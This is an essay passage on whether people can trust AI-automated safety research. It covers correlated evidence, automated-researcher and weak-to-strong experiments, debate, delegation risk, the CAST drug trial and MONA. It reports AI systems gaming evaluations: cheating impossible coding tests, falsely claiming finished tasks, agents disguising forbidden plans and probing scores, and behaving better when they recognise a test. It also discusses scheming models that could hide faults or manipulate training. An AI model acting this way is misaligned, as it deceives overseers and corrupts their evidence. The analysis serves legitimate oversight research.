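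Judging what a research result implies is a fuzzy task, and a particularly difficult one to supervise. Recognising a bus in a photograph is also fuzzy, since the exact criteria are hard to define, but people do it reliably. Their judgements about what research results imply can be wrong in systematic ways. Even work that seems routine includes such judgements. For example, an agent that tests another system for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for, how to interpret an ambiguous conversation and which results to emphasise.

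Training an agent on human approval can make its remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose its papers contain 100 errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 100 that they catch 10% of the time. Training on the reviewers' verdicts will strongly discourage the first kind of error but only weakly discourage the second. The agent's work will then contain fewer errors, and reviewers will become more confident in it, even though they still miss most of the errors that remain.

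Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model being tested that it is taking a test. A reviewer who notices this can easily correct it. Subtler clues are harder to find, since a model may identify a text's author from details that a person would not think to check.

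Today's AI systems make many errors that people can catch. When developers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29% of samples. The developers could recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. A reviewer of new research usually lacks such knowledge, and may have to read far more papers than a human team would produce.

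### Ten studies that share one assumption

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is sound. Suppose ten studies each favour the conclusion that a new model is safe by 2 to 1. If they are independent, together they favour it by

2^10 = 1,024 to 1.

Someone who began at even odds would now put the chance that the model is scheming at about 0.1%.

But suppose all ten studies assume that the model can't tell when it is being tested, and there is a 50% chance that this is false. A safe model always passes. A scheming model passes every test if the assumption is false and fails every test if it is true, so its chance of passing all ten tests is 50%, the same as its chance of passing one. Ten passes therefore favour safety by 1 / 0.5, or 2 to 1, no more than a single pass does, and the chance that the model is scheming is about 33%.

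Another hundred studies of this sort would not change that figure, but testing the assumption could. If tests reduced the chance that it is false from 50% to 10%, the same ten passes would favour safety by 10 to 1.

Bowkis and colleagues give an example in which ten papers all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. They expect such links between papers to be more common in automated research, because many copies of one model share their training and may make the same mistakes. Human reviewers also share biases. Some connections are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but others may be unknown. Selecting a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would have to trust whoever selected them, possibly another agent.

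### An experiment with automated researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which reports an experiment on the kind of safety work that is easiest to measure. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and compliance with *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, they picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve.

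Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agents then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received a score, shared the result and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

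The score came from three to five public benchmarks for each failure. On each one, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

Raising an honesty score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another scores √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%. A method that makes no progress on either benchmark scores zero, even if it does well on the other.

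The agents made progress on all ten failures. Anthropic, which ran the fellowship programme behind the study, reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports an earlier experiment in which AI agents also outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one, a problem on which progress can be measured.

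To compare the AI agents with people, Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had published on at least one of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150.

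The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure. Choosing the highest of so many scores also exaggerates the quality of the winning method. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average.

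The size of the agents' advantage also depends on which human result they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. Anthropic describes Claude's best method as 20% better than the best human proposal. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply, but much weaker evidence that they have better ideas than people. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique.

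### What the held-out tests show

A method can improve a benchmark score without making a model behave better elsewhere. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the methods on benchmarks that the agents had never seen, which differed to varying degrees from the ones the agents had used.

| Failure | Benchmarks the agents used | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | Text-based attacks | Attacks on an agent using tools |
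| Deception | Lying under pressure | A new set of incentives to deceive |
| Power seeking | Text-adventure games and other scenarios | Other games from the same collection |
| Privacy violations | Several privacy tests | Cases about a different regulation |

The highest-scoring method for each failure beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark in all ten cases. Selected methods also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

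The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents new situations and talks to the model under test, and a judge model scores the worst behaviour in the conversation. The selected methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison. These results are useful evidence because nobody had used them to choose the methods. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, and another Claude model had proposed the methods. If the models share a blind spot, the audit may miss the same problem that the agents missed.

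The methods may also have done some harm. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents improved benchmark scores without degrading the models' capabilities, though Chen and colleagues are more cautious. They rejected methods that caused a clear drop in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but they had so few test questions that they could usually detect a drop only if it exceeded 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten selected methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

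If the methods had no effect on this ability, and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all ten scores dropping in independent tests would be 1 in 1,024. But the tests were not independent, because they used the same 200 prompts and only five models. One unusually high starting score could therefore make several methods look harmful. Counting the tests as five independent results gives a chance of 1 in 32. The methods probably still caused some loss of ability, but the evidence is weaker than ten drops suggest.

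Benchmarks can also miss rare failures. The benchmarks in the study averaged about 200 test examples. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would have a 2% chance of appearing in 200, but it would happen about 100 times in a million conversations with real users. Some failures have no benchmark because nobody has discovered them. Chen and colleagues also say they did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

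In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap on Petri's measures of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result is less informative than the earlier audits because Sonnet 5 had been optimising the Petri score itself. Anthropic's full safety training also has to address more than those ten failures.

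Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In the others, agents disguised a forbidden plan or copied a benchmark's format. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the researchers reported as the best. The amount of undetected cheating is unknown. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of the cheating because Claude still tends to reveal in its written reasoning that it plans to cheat, but it warns that future models might not.

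The blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper's wording is rightly more cautious, because people chose the benchmarks and manually inspected about 25 examples and 25 responses from each candidate. If they misjudged what a benchmark measures, the agents will have optimised the wrong thing. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to invent their own measures eventually, and a hidden flaw in one could affect every later study that relies on it.

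### Can developers get feedback safely?

Developers can learn about safety methods before a catastrophe by trying them on weaker models, whose failures do little harm. They can then release a stronger model in stages, first in an isolated test environment, then to a few users with limited permissions, and more widely only if nothing goes wrong. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, most of what they learn should still apply.

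Carlsmith argues that such evidence can support predictions about untested situations. For example, before you hand a friend a kitchen knife, you can be confident he won't stab you, because you already know a lot about him. Carlsmith also points out that if a new model brings new problems, researchers can study that model directly, as long as it can't immediately escape their control.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Current models are often easy to catch because they write down their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. A method that works on them may fail on a more capable model that does neither. New abilities could also undermine many results at once. For example, a model might learn *gradient hacking*, which means manipulating its own training, perhaps to protect its goals. Every earlier study that assumed models could not do this would become unreliable,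 even if the new model were only slightly more capable overall.

Staged release has a similar weakness. Suppose a model completes 10,000 low-risk tasks without a serious failure. If its failure rate were 0.03%, it would have only a 5% chance of that record, so the rate is probably lower. But even a rate of 0.03% would mean 300 failures in a million tasks. The estimate also assumes that the model will behave the same way when it has more power. A model that deliberately holds back harmful behavior until then could have the same record on low-risk tasks.

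Carlsmith agrees that AI systems could subvert the tests, but he thinks experiments can help detect or prevent this. Testing weaker models and releasing systems in stages should reveal common failures, such as inventing facts or flattering users, well before they cause a disaster. These methods offer much less protection against a rare failure, or against a system that waits for a better opportunity to misbehave.

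One way to improve the assessments, used in scalable oversight, is to divide them into smaller questions that people can judge with AI help. In *debate*, two AI systems argue over a claim until a person has to judge only one important step. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods don't solve the problem of the ten studies, because someone still has to combine answers that may all be wrong for the same reason.

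They also suggest practising on questions with known answers. Non-experts could use AI help to assess work that an expert can check, or agents could attempt a research problem that people solved after the agents' training data ended. In another exercise, one team would instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI assistance. The first team's list of planted errors would provide the ground truth within days. The list would not include the agent's accidental mistakes, which the second team might be worse at finding.

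## Whether success on checkable tasks justifies trust on uncheckable ones

Many uses of AI, like exercises with planted errors, depend on extrapolating from answers that people can check to answers that they can't. AlphaFold's users do this when they trust a confidence score for a protein whose structure no laboratory has measured. A minister who followed a system's foreign policy advice because the system is excellent at mathematics would be extrapolating much further.

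### What the inference assumes

The inference is that a system was right wherever people could check its answers, so it is probably also right where they can't.

Suppose a company gives an AI system 1,250 tasks. The staff can check 1,000 of the answers and find that 950 are right, so the system's accuracy on tasks of that kind is about 95%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. Nobody can check the other 250 answers. The system's accuracy on all 1,250 tasks could be anywhere from 76%, if all 250 are wrong, to 96%, if all 250 are right. By checking more answers of the first kind, the company could make the 95% figure more precise, but it would learn nothing about the 250.

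To narrow that range, the company has to make three assumptions about the system.

1. It uses the same abilities on both kinds of task. A coding agent may succeed by running its program, reading the error messages and trying again. It can't do that with a merger.
2. It has the same aim, which is to be right. If people check answers perfectly, a system that tries to be right and one that tries to be judged right will behave alike. They differ once the judges can be fooled.
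3. It doesn't behave differently when it expects no check.

A good record is some evidence for the first assumption. It is much weaker evidence for the other two, because a system whose only goal was to pass the checks could have the same record.

### The case for relying on it

Carlsmith suggests testing the inference on a smaller scale. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train an AI on level 1 only and test it on level 2. If it does well, it has succeeded once on problems harder than those it was trained on, as it would need to do again at level 3.

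Evidence about the system's aims can also help justify trust. Carlsmith imagines a manager whose code reviews catch honest mistakes but not bugs that an employee has deliberately hidden. The reviews are still good enough if the manager has other reasons to believe the employee isn't hiding any. For an AI, such reasons might come from tools that show what it is trying to do, even when nobody can judge the result. But people usually know more about a colleague's motives than about an AI's.

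There is also a practical argument for trusting AI on questions of strategy. Governments and companies already follow human advisers whose judgement nobody has tested. Well-known commentators work mostly from public information, which an AI can read too. Evaluators can test an AI on thousands of forecasting questions and check its answers for contradictions, but most prominent people would refuse such tests. If the AI did better than they did on every available test, a government might reasonably prefer its advice, even if nobody could confirm the most important parts.

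This is a good reason to compare AI advice with the advice people would otherwise take, rather than with perfection. But people have long experience of how human advisers go wrong, and much less of how AI does. Human advisers also tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas a hundred ministries that consult the same model may all get the same wrong advice.

### Experiments with a weaker supervisor

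Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure how well success on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that nobody can grade. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor and a much stronger model in place of the superhuman AI.

They first trained the weak model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained the strong model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on the correct answers. The *performance gap recovered* is

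(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the student is the strong model trained on the weak labels and the ceiling is the copy trained on correct ones. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that merely copied its supervisor would recover nothing.

On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 had already learned a lot about these subjects, so even faulty labels could show it what the task was. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. The researchers also tried rewarding the student for its own confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% of the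 gap.

The results were worse on the other two tasks. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing. When predicting people's preferences between chatbot answers, as reward models are trained to do, students usually recovered only about 10%. Of the three tasks, this one is the most like judging advice.

The experiment also had advantages that people supervising a superhuman AI would lack. Burns and colleagues needed the correct answers to calculate how much of the gap they had recovered, and they consulted them many times while improving their methods. To limit the effect of this repeated checking, they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later. The strong models had also learned from text by people who could do these tasks well, and knowledge that no one has written down might be harder to draw out.

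Wen and colleagues used the same measure in their automated experiment, with newer and smaller models. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap on a set of chat preferences. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. The 97% is probably an overestimate, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked.

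The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on new data from mathematics and coding. The better one worked on both. The other worked only on mathematics, because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much worse on coding. The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, but the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied it badly, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular data and models.

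Some agents cheated in ways the team had not predicted. An agent could find the right answer to a test question by changing only that answer and seeing whether the score rose. On coding tasks, agents were supposed to assess programs with the weak model's help, but they ran the programs instead. Both tricks work only when a task is checkable, so a system that relies on them could have an excellent record on checkable tasks without being able to do as well on tasks that have no grader.

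### Harder tasks and different tasks

Carlsmith's test also assumes that the step from level 2 to level 3 resembles the step from level 1 to level 2. To study such steps, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six public datasets by difficulty. They used the results of thousands of language models and a formula from educational testing, which gives the chance that a model answers correctly as

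1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and about a 27% chance if the question is one unit harder. Fitting the formula to all the results estimates each question's difficulty.

The researchers divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped less as the gap between levels grew, and across large gaps it sometimes made a model worse than before. Earlier studies had conflicting results, and in one of them training on easy questions prepared models for hard ones almost as well as training on hard questions did. On the newer evidence, Carlsmith's method is more trustworthy for a small step in difficulty than for a large one.

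It may be hard to tell how large a step is. Features that people associate with difficulty, such as the number of reasoning steps, often had little to do with how hard questions were for the models. The correlation was 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. The formula gives a better measure, but using it requires knowing which answers were right, so nobody could use it to find out how much harder level 3 is.

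Uncheckable tasks may also differ in kind from checkable ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that almost every training method tested on small problems also helped models with larger problems of the same type, but the models had more trouble when the same procedure came in a different form. Moving from mathematics to foreign policy is a much larger change, so success may carry over even less.

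In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer more directly. They trained one copy of a small language model on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers, and another on open-ended conversation, using a reward model to score its replies. The table also includes the untrained model and an existing model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects.

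| Training | Mathematics problems solved | Win rate in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| 5,000 mathematics problems | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| 230,000 checkable questions | 77.0% | 30.3% |
| 5,000 conversation prompts | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Practice on mathematics made the model much better at conversation, so the two tasks seem to require some of the same abilities. But the gain levelled off at about half the gain from practising conversation directly, and adding many more checkable questions didn't raise it. Conversation practice transferred better, improving mathematics almost as much as mathematics practice did.

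The mathematics scores compare answers with known solutions, but the conversation scores come from another AI that judged which reply was better. With a different AI judge, the win rates of the two models that Yin and colleagues trained fell from 29.9% to 8.9% and from 61.2% to 21.9%, though their order stayed the same. The conversation model had itself been trained to satisfy a model of human preferences. Longer replies and better formatting don't explain its lead, because it kept that lead on a second test that discounts both. AI judges preferred its replies, but the experiment can't show whether its advice was better.

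The same doubt applies to safety research. Chen and colleagues used agents to improve measurable behaviour in small models, but they warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

### Systems that recognise a test

In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they classify a prompt as a likely test. The third assumption is therefore already doubtful for some systems. It can fail even if a model has no long-term plan, because the model may simply have learned during training to respond more cautiously to certain kinds of prompt.

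Suppose a system does something harmful in 5% of real situations, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. It will fail only 0.5% of tests, a tenth of its real rate. Running more tests will make that estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 5%.

Developers can make tests look more like ordinary use, for instance by copying real requests. If the system then recognised only half of the tests, it would fail 2.5% of them, much closer to its true failure rate. But this doesn't help with tasks that are obviously uncheckable. A system asked for a thirty-year nuclear strategy can work out that nobody has the right answer, even if it can't recognise tests. It could behave perfectly on every task that people might check, including the disguised tests, and still behave differently on this one.

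Carlsmith's method of testing at successive levels would fail against a system that did this deliberately. He proposes looking inside the system for signs of deception as well as studying its behaviour, but a sufficiently capable AI might be able to manipulate its internal states too.

### Is checking easier than producing?

People can examine a system's answer with help from other AI systems instead of relying on its track record. This is more likely to work if checking an answer is easier than producing it, as it often is. Finding two primes whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

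It can be easier to produce a good answer than to judge somebody else's. A computer can multiply two enormous primes in an instant, but someone who receives only the product may find it far harder to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Similarly, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

One reply is that the producer should supply whatever the checker needs to verify the answer. Someone who multiplied two primes can give the checker both primes. A customer who wants a program that stops can send back any program whose behaviour is unclear and ask for a simpler one. This often works, but it also rejects some excellent answers. AlphaGo could not have played move 37 under this rule, because nobody in the room could confirm that it was good.

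Hidden faults are a more serious difficulty. A security researcher can prove that a program has a weakness by breaking in through it. No similar demonstration can prove that a million lines of code have no weakness, or that a plan contains no hidden danger, because the fault could be anywhere. If an AI wanted to conceal a fault, it would need only one place that the people checking its work overlooked.

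A second AI could search the software for faults, and people would need to check only the ones it reported. Each repair makes the software safer. But when the reports stop, the software may be sound, or the second AI may be unable to find the faults that remain.

The approach also assumes that people can recognise a real fault once someone points it out. This seems true for software, where it is hard to think of a weakness that stays in doubt after a clear demonstration. But that is weaker evidence than it seems, because people would have trouble recognising a counterexample. Juries may be a warning, since they hear each side attack the other's case and still reach wrong verdicts, though those mistakes may come from poor evidence or prejudice rather than an inability to follow a correct objection.

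### Debate and short claims of error

Debate between two AI systems is one way to organise the search. Suppose one AI states the total of 1,024 numbers and another disputes it. The judge has time to look up only one number. The first AI has to give separate totals for the two halves of the list, which must add up to the total it claimed. If that total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too, and the second AI says which. They then split that half the same way. After ten rounds only one number is left, and the judge looks it up.

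*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proof that a judge with limited computing power can settle disputes like this for a broad class of problems, including some the judge could not solve. But the opponent must be able to find the faulty half, and the last step must be something the judge can look up. A claim that a merger will raise profits can be divided into claims about customers, competitors and staff, but the debate may still end with a question nobody can look up, such as how a rival's chief executive will react.

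Marro and colleagues use short claims of error to compare AI systems on questions that people may be unable to answer. Each claim has to identify something specific, such as a counterexample or a step that doesn't follow. One model writes a question and an answer, and the other models look for mistakes in them. A single confirmed mistake removes the question. Otherwise, the other models answer the question, and the model that wrote it looks for mistakes in their answers.

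The two models can argue about the claim for up to five turns each. A panel of other models then votes on it, and if the panel is not unanimous, a person decides. An answer counts as correct if nobody establishes an error in it. An answer also loses if it leaves out steps that a judge would need, so the rules favour answers that people can check.

The researchers tried this with eight models, which gave 2,464 answers to 352 mathematics questions. People with master's degrees or doctorates settled the disputed claims in about 90 hours. The resulting ranking of the models correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with their scores on three established mathematics tests. That is a fairly easy standard, since the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2.

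GPT-3.5, the weakest model at answering the questions, could replace the human judges with little effect on the ranking. Another comparison used a strong model, GPT-5.4, in place of the ground truth. The models' critiques agreed with it 88–96% of the time, although the share of questions the models answered correctly ranged from 16% to 99%. Finding errors therefore seems much easier than avoiding them, at least in mathematics. But GPT-5.4 can make mistakes too, and any that the other models share would count as agreement.

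### When nobody finds an error

Although a confirmed error proves that an answer is wrong, an answer can survive because the critics who examined it missed an error. In the same experiment, GPT-5.4 judged 3,779 pairs of surviving answers, each pair answering the same question, and found that the two answers contradicted each other in 160 pairs (4.2%). If those judgments are correct, the critics missed at least one error in each of the 160 pairs.

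Contradictions appeared in 14–18% of pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and in at most 0.4% of pairs from the strongest models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer errors escape as models improve. The lower rate could also be partly because strong models make the same errors, which would not show up as contradictions.

When a critic searches an answer for errors and finds none, the value of that result depends on how good the critic is. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong before anyone examines it, and the critic never persuades a judge of an error that isn't there.

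| Critic's chance of finding an existing error | Chance that the answer is wrong if the critic finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 28% |

Researchers can estimate the first column with planted errors. But if they apply that estimate to work that nobody understands, they are again inferring from success on checkable tasks to trust on uncheckable ones, this time for the critic instead of the system that produced the answer.

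Confirmation, or at least refutation, can also come from stronger critics who re-examine the same answers later. An answer that passes review in 2026 may be refuted in 2028. This works best in subjects like mathematics, where a person can usually point to the specific mistake.

Marro and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work for policy analysis. A critic reviewing advice on nuclear deterrence might find nearly every misquoted treaty and arithmetic mistake, but have almost no way to show that a different policy would have been safer. Its chance of catching a bad choice of policy is closer to the bottom row of the table, so if it raises no objection to the policy, that should barely affect anyone's confidence in the advice.

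## Deciding what to delegate: delay, cost of error and reversibility

A government or company often has to decide whether to follow an AI's advice before anyone can confirm it. Even if events will eventually show whether the advice was right, the risk of following it also depends on how much harm an error would do in the meantime and whether anyone could undo that harm.

### What a delay costs

Suppose an AI system makes ten decisions a day for a company. It gets 1% of them wrong because of a fault nobody has noticed, and each wrong decision costs 100 units. If someone finds and fixes the fault after T days, the expected loss by then is

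10 × 0.01 × 100 × T = 10T.

That is 10 units if it takes a day and 18,250 if it takes five years. The company learns the same thing in both cases, but the five-year total is 1,825 times as large.

Delegating can be worthwhile despite a long delay. If each decision also saves 2 units of work, the system saves 20 units a day and loses 10, so it is worth using even if nobody ever finds the fault. But the company has to know the error rate to work this out. If the true rate were 5%, the system would lose 50 units a day and still save only 20, leaving the company 30 units worse off after a day and 54,750 after five years. Delay therefore does the most harm when people have misjudged how reliable a system is, and it also keeps them from discovering the mistake.

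### Losses that nobody can undo

This calculation assumes that the company can absorb each loss and carry on. Now suppose that one error in a thousand bankrupts it. In five years the system makes 18,250 decisions, and the chance that at least one of them is fatal is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.001)^18,250 ≈ 17%.

Finding the fault sooner helps only because the company makes fewer decisions before fixing it. If a single decision carries all the risk, as a merger or a nuclear strategy might, finding the fault afterwards doesn't help.

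Averages can hide this kind of risk. For example, a bet with a 99% chance of increasing your money by 10% and a 1% chance of losing all of it multiplies your money by 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.089 per round on average. But if you bet everything each time, your chance of having any money left after 500 rounds is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The average stays high because the few players who never lose become enormously rich.

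*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes reversibility among the features of a task that should determine how tightly to control the AI doing it. For example, a user can discard an email that an AI has drafted but can't take back one that it has sent.

The decision to delegate can also become hard to reverse. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI agents, warns that organisations under pressure to be productive tend to delegate more and more. Under the framework, teams should record what they have delegated and why, and treat giving a task back to people as routine. A company that has dismissed the people who used to do the work can't hand it back quickly, even if it discovers an error within a day.

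### Testing before acting

Testing an answer before acting on it can catch an error before it does harm. If the company tested every decision first and caught 90% of the errors, its expected loss would fall from 10 units a day to 1, and its five-year risk of bankruptcy from 17% to about 2%. Mathematicians can test the Navier–Stokes theorem in this way by running the Lean check before they build on the result. People who learn of an error only after acting can use that knowledge only for later decisions.

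In a clinical trial, participants take a drug before anyone knows whether it helps. Other patients can benefit from the result, but only if their doctors wait for it before prescribing the drug.

### The CAST heart-drug trial

People often try to shorten the wait by measuring an early stand-in for the outcome they care about. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart patients drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. People who had many of these beats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and the beats could turn into a fatal rhythm, so suppressing them seemed likely to save lives. A portable heart monitor could show whether a drug suppressed the beats.

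The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to find out whether the drugs saved lives. The researchers recruited 2,309 people who had survived a heart attack and tried them on three drugs. In 1,727 (75%), one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats. Only these patients entered the main trial, in which the researchers randomly gave them an active drug or a placebo. The main trial was double-blind, according to a registry entry on Veeva, so neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking the placebo.

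The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Arrhythmia deaths and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), with about one additional death for every 22 patients treated. The early measure had predicted success for all of these patients, since each had responded well to a drug by that measure.

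The researchers stopped giving the two drugs in April 1989. The third, moricizine, had not significantly increased deaths by then, so they kept testing it. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, they later stopped that part of the trial early too, because more patients were dying on the drug.

US regulators had approved flecainide in 1985 for a more dangerous rhythm disorder, and doctors later prescribed it much more widely. By the time the warning came, more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking flecainide or encainide, according to manufacturers' estimates in Maloney (1989), *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Many of them were unlike the trial's patients, so we can't calculate how many died because of the drugs. If a tenth of the 200,000 had faced the same increase in risk as the trial's patients, about 930 more people would have died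 in ten months.

People disagree about what went wrong. The usual lesson is that doctors should trust trials over plausible explanations of how a drug works. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, Holman emphasises the drug companies' financial interests and thinks the case doesn't justify such a general lesson. Maloney notes that advertisements in medical journals had played down the risk that the drugs would cause dangerous rhythms. Both explanations could be partly right, since a weak stand-in is easier to believe in when companies profit from it.

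### When a stand-in is valid

A stand-in is valid for a decision if the decision's effect on the stand-in reliably predicts its effect on the outcome that matters. Extra heartbeats predicted death among people who had not taken the drugs, but that was not enough. A drug can also affect survival in other ways:

total effect on deaths = effect through extra beats + effect through everything else.

The heart monitor informed only the first part. Even if suppressing the beats had saved one patient in every hundred, the drugs could have killed five or six others in some other way, which would roughly match the result of CAST.

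A stand-in can also make a good treatment look useless. Maloney reports that beta blockers improved survival after heart attacks, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats. A doctor who judged drugs only by how well they suppressed these beats might have preferred encainide to beta blockers.

The best evidence for a stand-in comes from similar decisions whose final outcomes people already know. If trials of ten earlier drugs had shown that those with the largest effect on the stand-in also saved the most lives, doctors would have good reason to use the stand-in to judge an eleventh drug that works the same way. They would have less reason if the new drug worked differently.

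A stand-in can also become unreliable once someone optimises for it, as with the hospital waiting lists described earlier.

Doctors can also apply the result of a good trial too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they have applied CAST's findings to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial did not study. Some of those patients may have missed a useful drug.

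### Should AI learn from consequences?

AI developers have to choose between early judgements and later outcomes when they decide what to reward. David Silver and Richard Sutton argued for rewarding outcomes in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

Silver and Sutton object to what they call human *prejudgement*, in which an expert rates an AI's proposal before anyone has tried it. If the expert undervalues a good strategy, the system gets no reward for finding it, so the expert's understanding limits how good the system can become. They would instead use *grounded* rewards, which come from what happens afterwards. Someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than an expert who has only read it. A health assistant could learn from its user's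 heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results.

They also point out that people have overturned mistaken ideas by testing them against the world. An AI trained only on human thought from 300 years ago might reason about physics in Newton's terms, and without new experiments it would have no way to discover what Newton got wrong. They cite AlphaProof as a modern success. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. But mistakes there do little harm, because the software rejects a bad proof before anyone uses it. An assistant that learns from its users' health has to try its advice on them before it can find out whether the advice was good.

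Silver and Sutton suggest keeping such systems under control by letting users guide the reward. If someone asks for help getting fitter, the system could combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a score, then adjust the score if the user is unhappy with the results.

CAST shows how this could go wrong. A heart monitor's reading is a grounded signal, and an assistant rewarded for reducing extra heartbeats could have learned to recommend encainide. A satisfied user would have had no reason to change the reward, because only a large trial revealed the drug's danger.

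Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies that the proposal does not solve the problem of the system's aims. A system can learn to get a high reward without acquiring the aim its developers intended. For example, if it is rewarded when users report being satisfied, it may learn to influence the reports.

Silver and Sutton could be right that experience makes AI more capable even if Byrnes is right about its aims. Their practical disagreement is over whether people would notice a bad aim and correct it in time. People probably would if the system recommended bad cakes, but it's much less clear that they would if it were better than they are at planning and persuasion and its advice took years to show results.

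### MONA: rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method that deliberately keeps human judgement as a limit. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an early action sets up a later trick.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose each step i for the total reward it leads to:

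r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_T.

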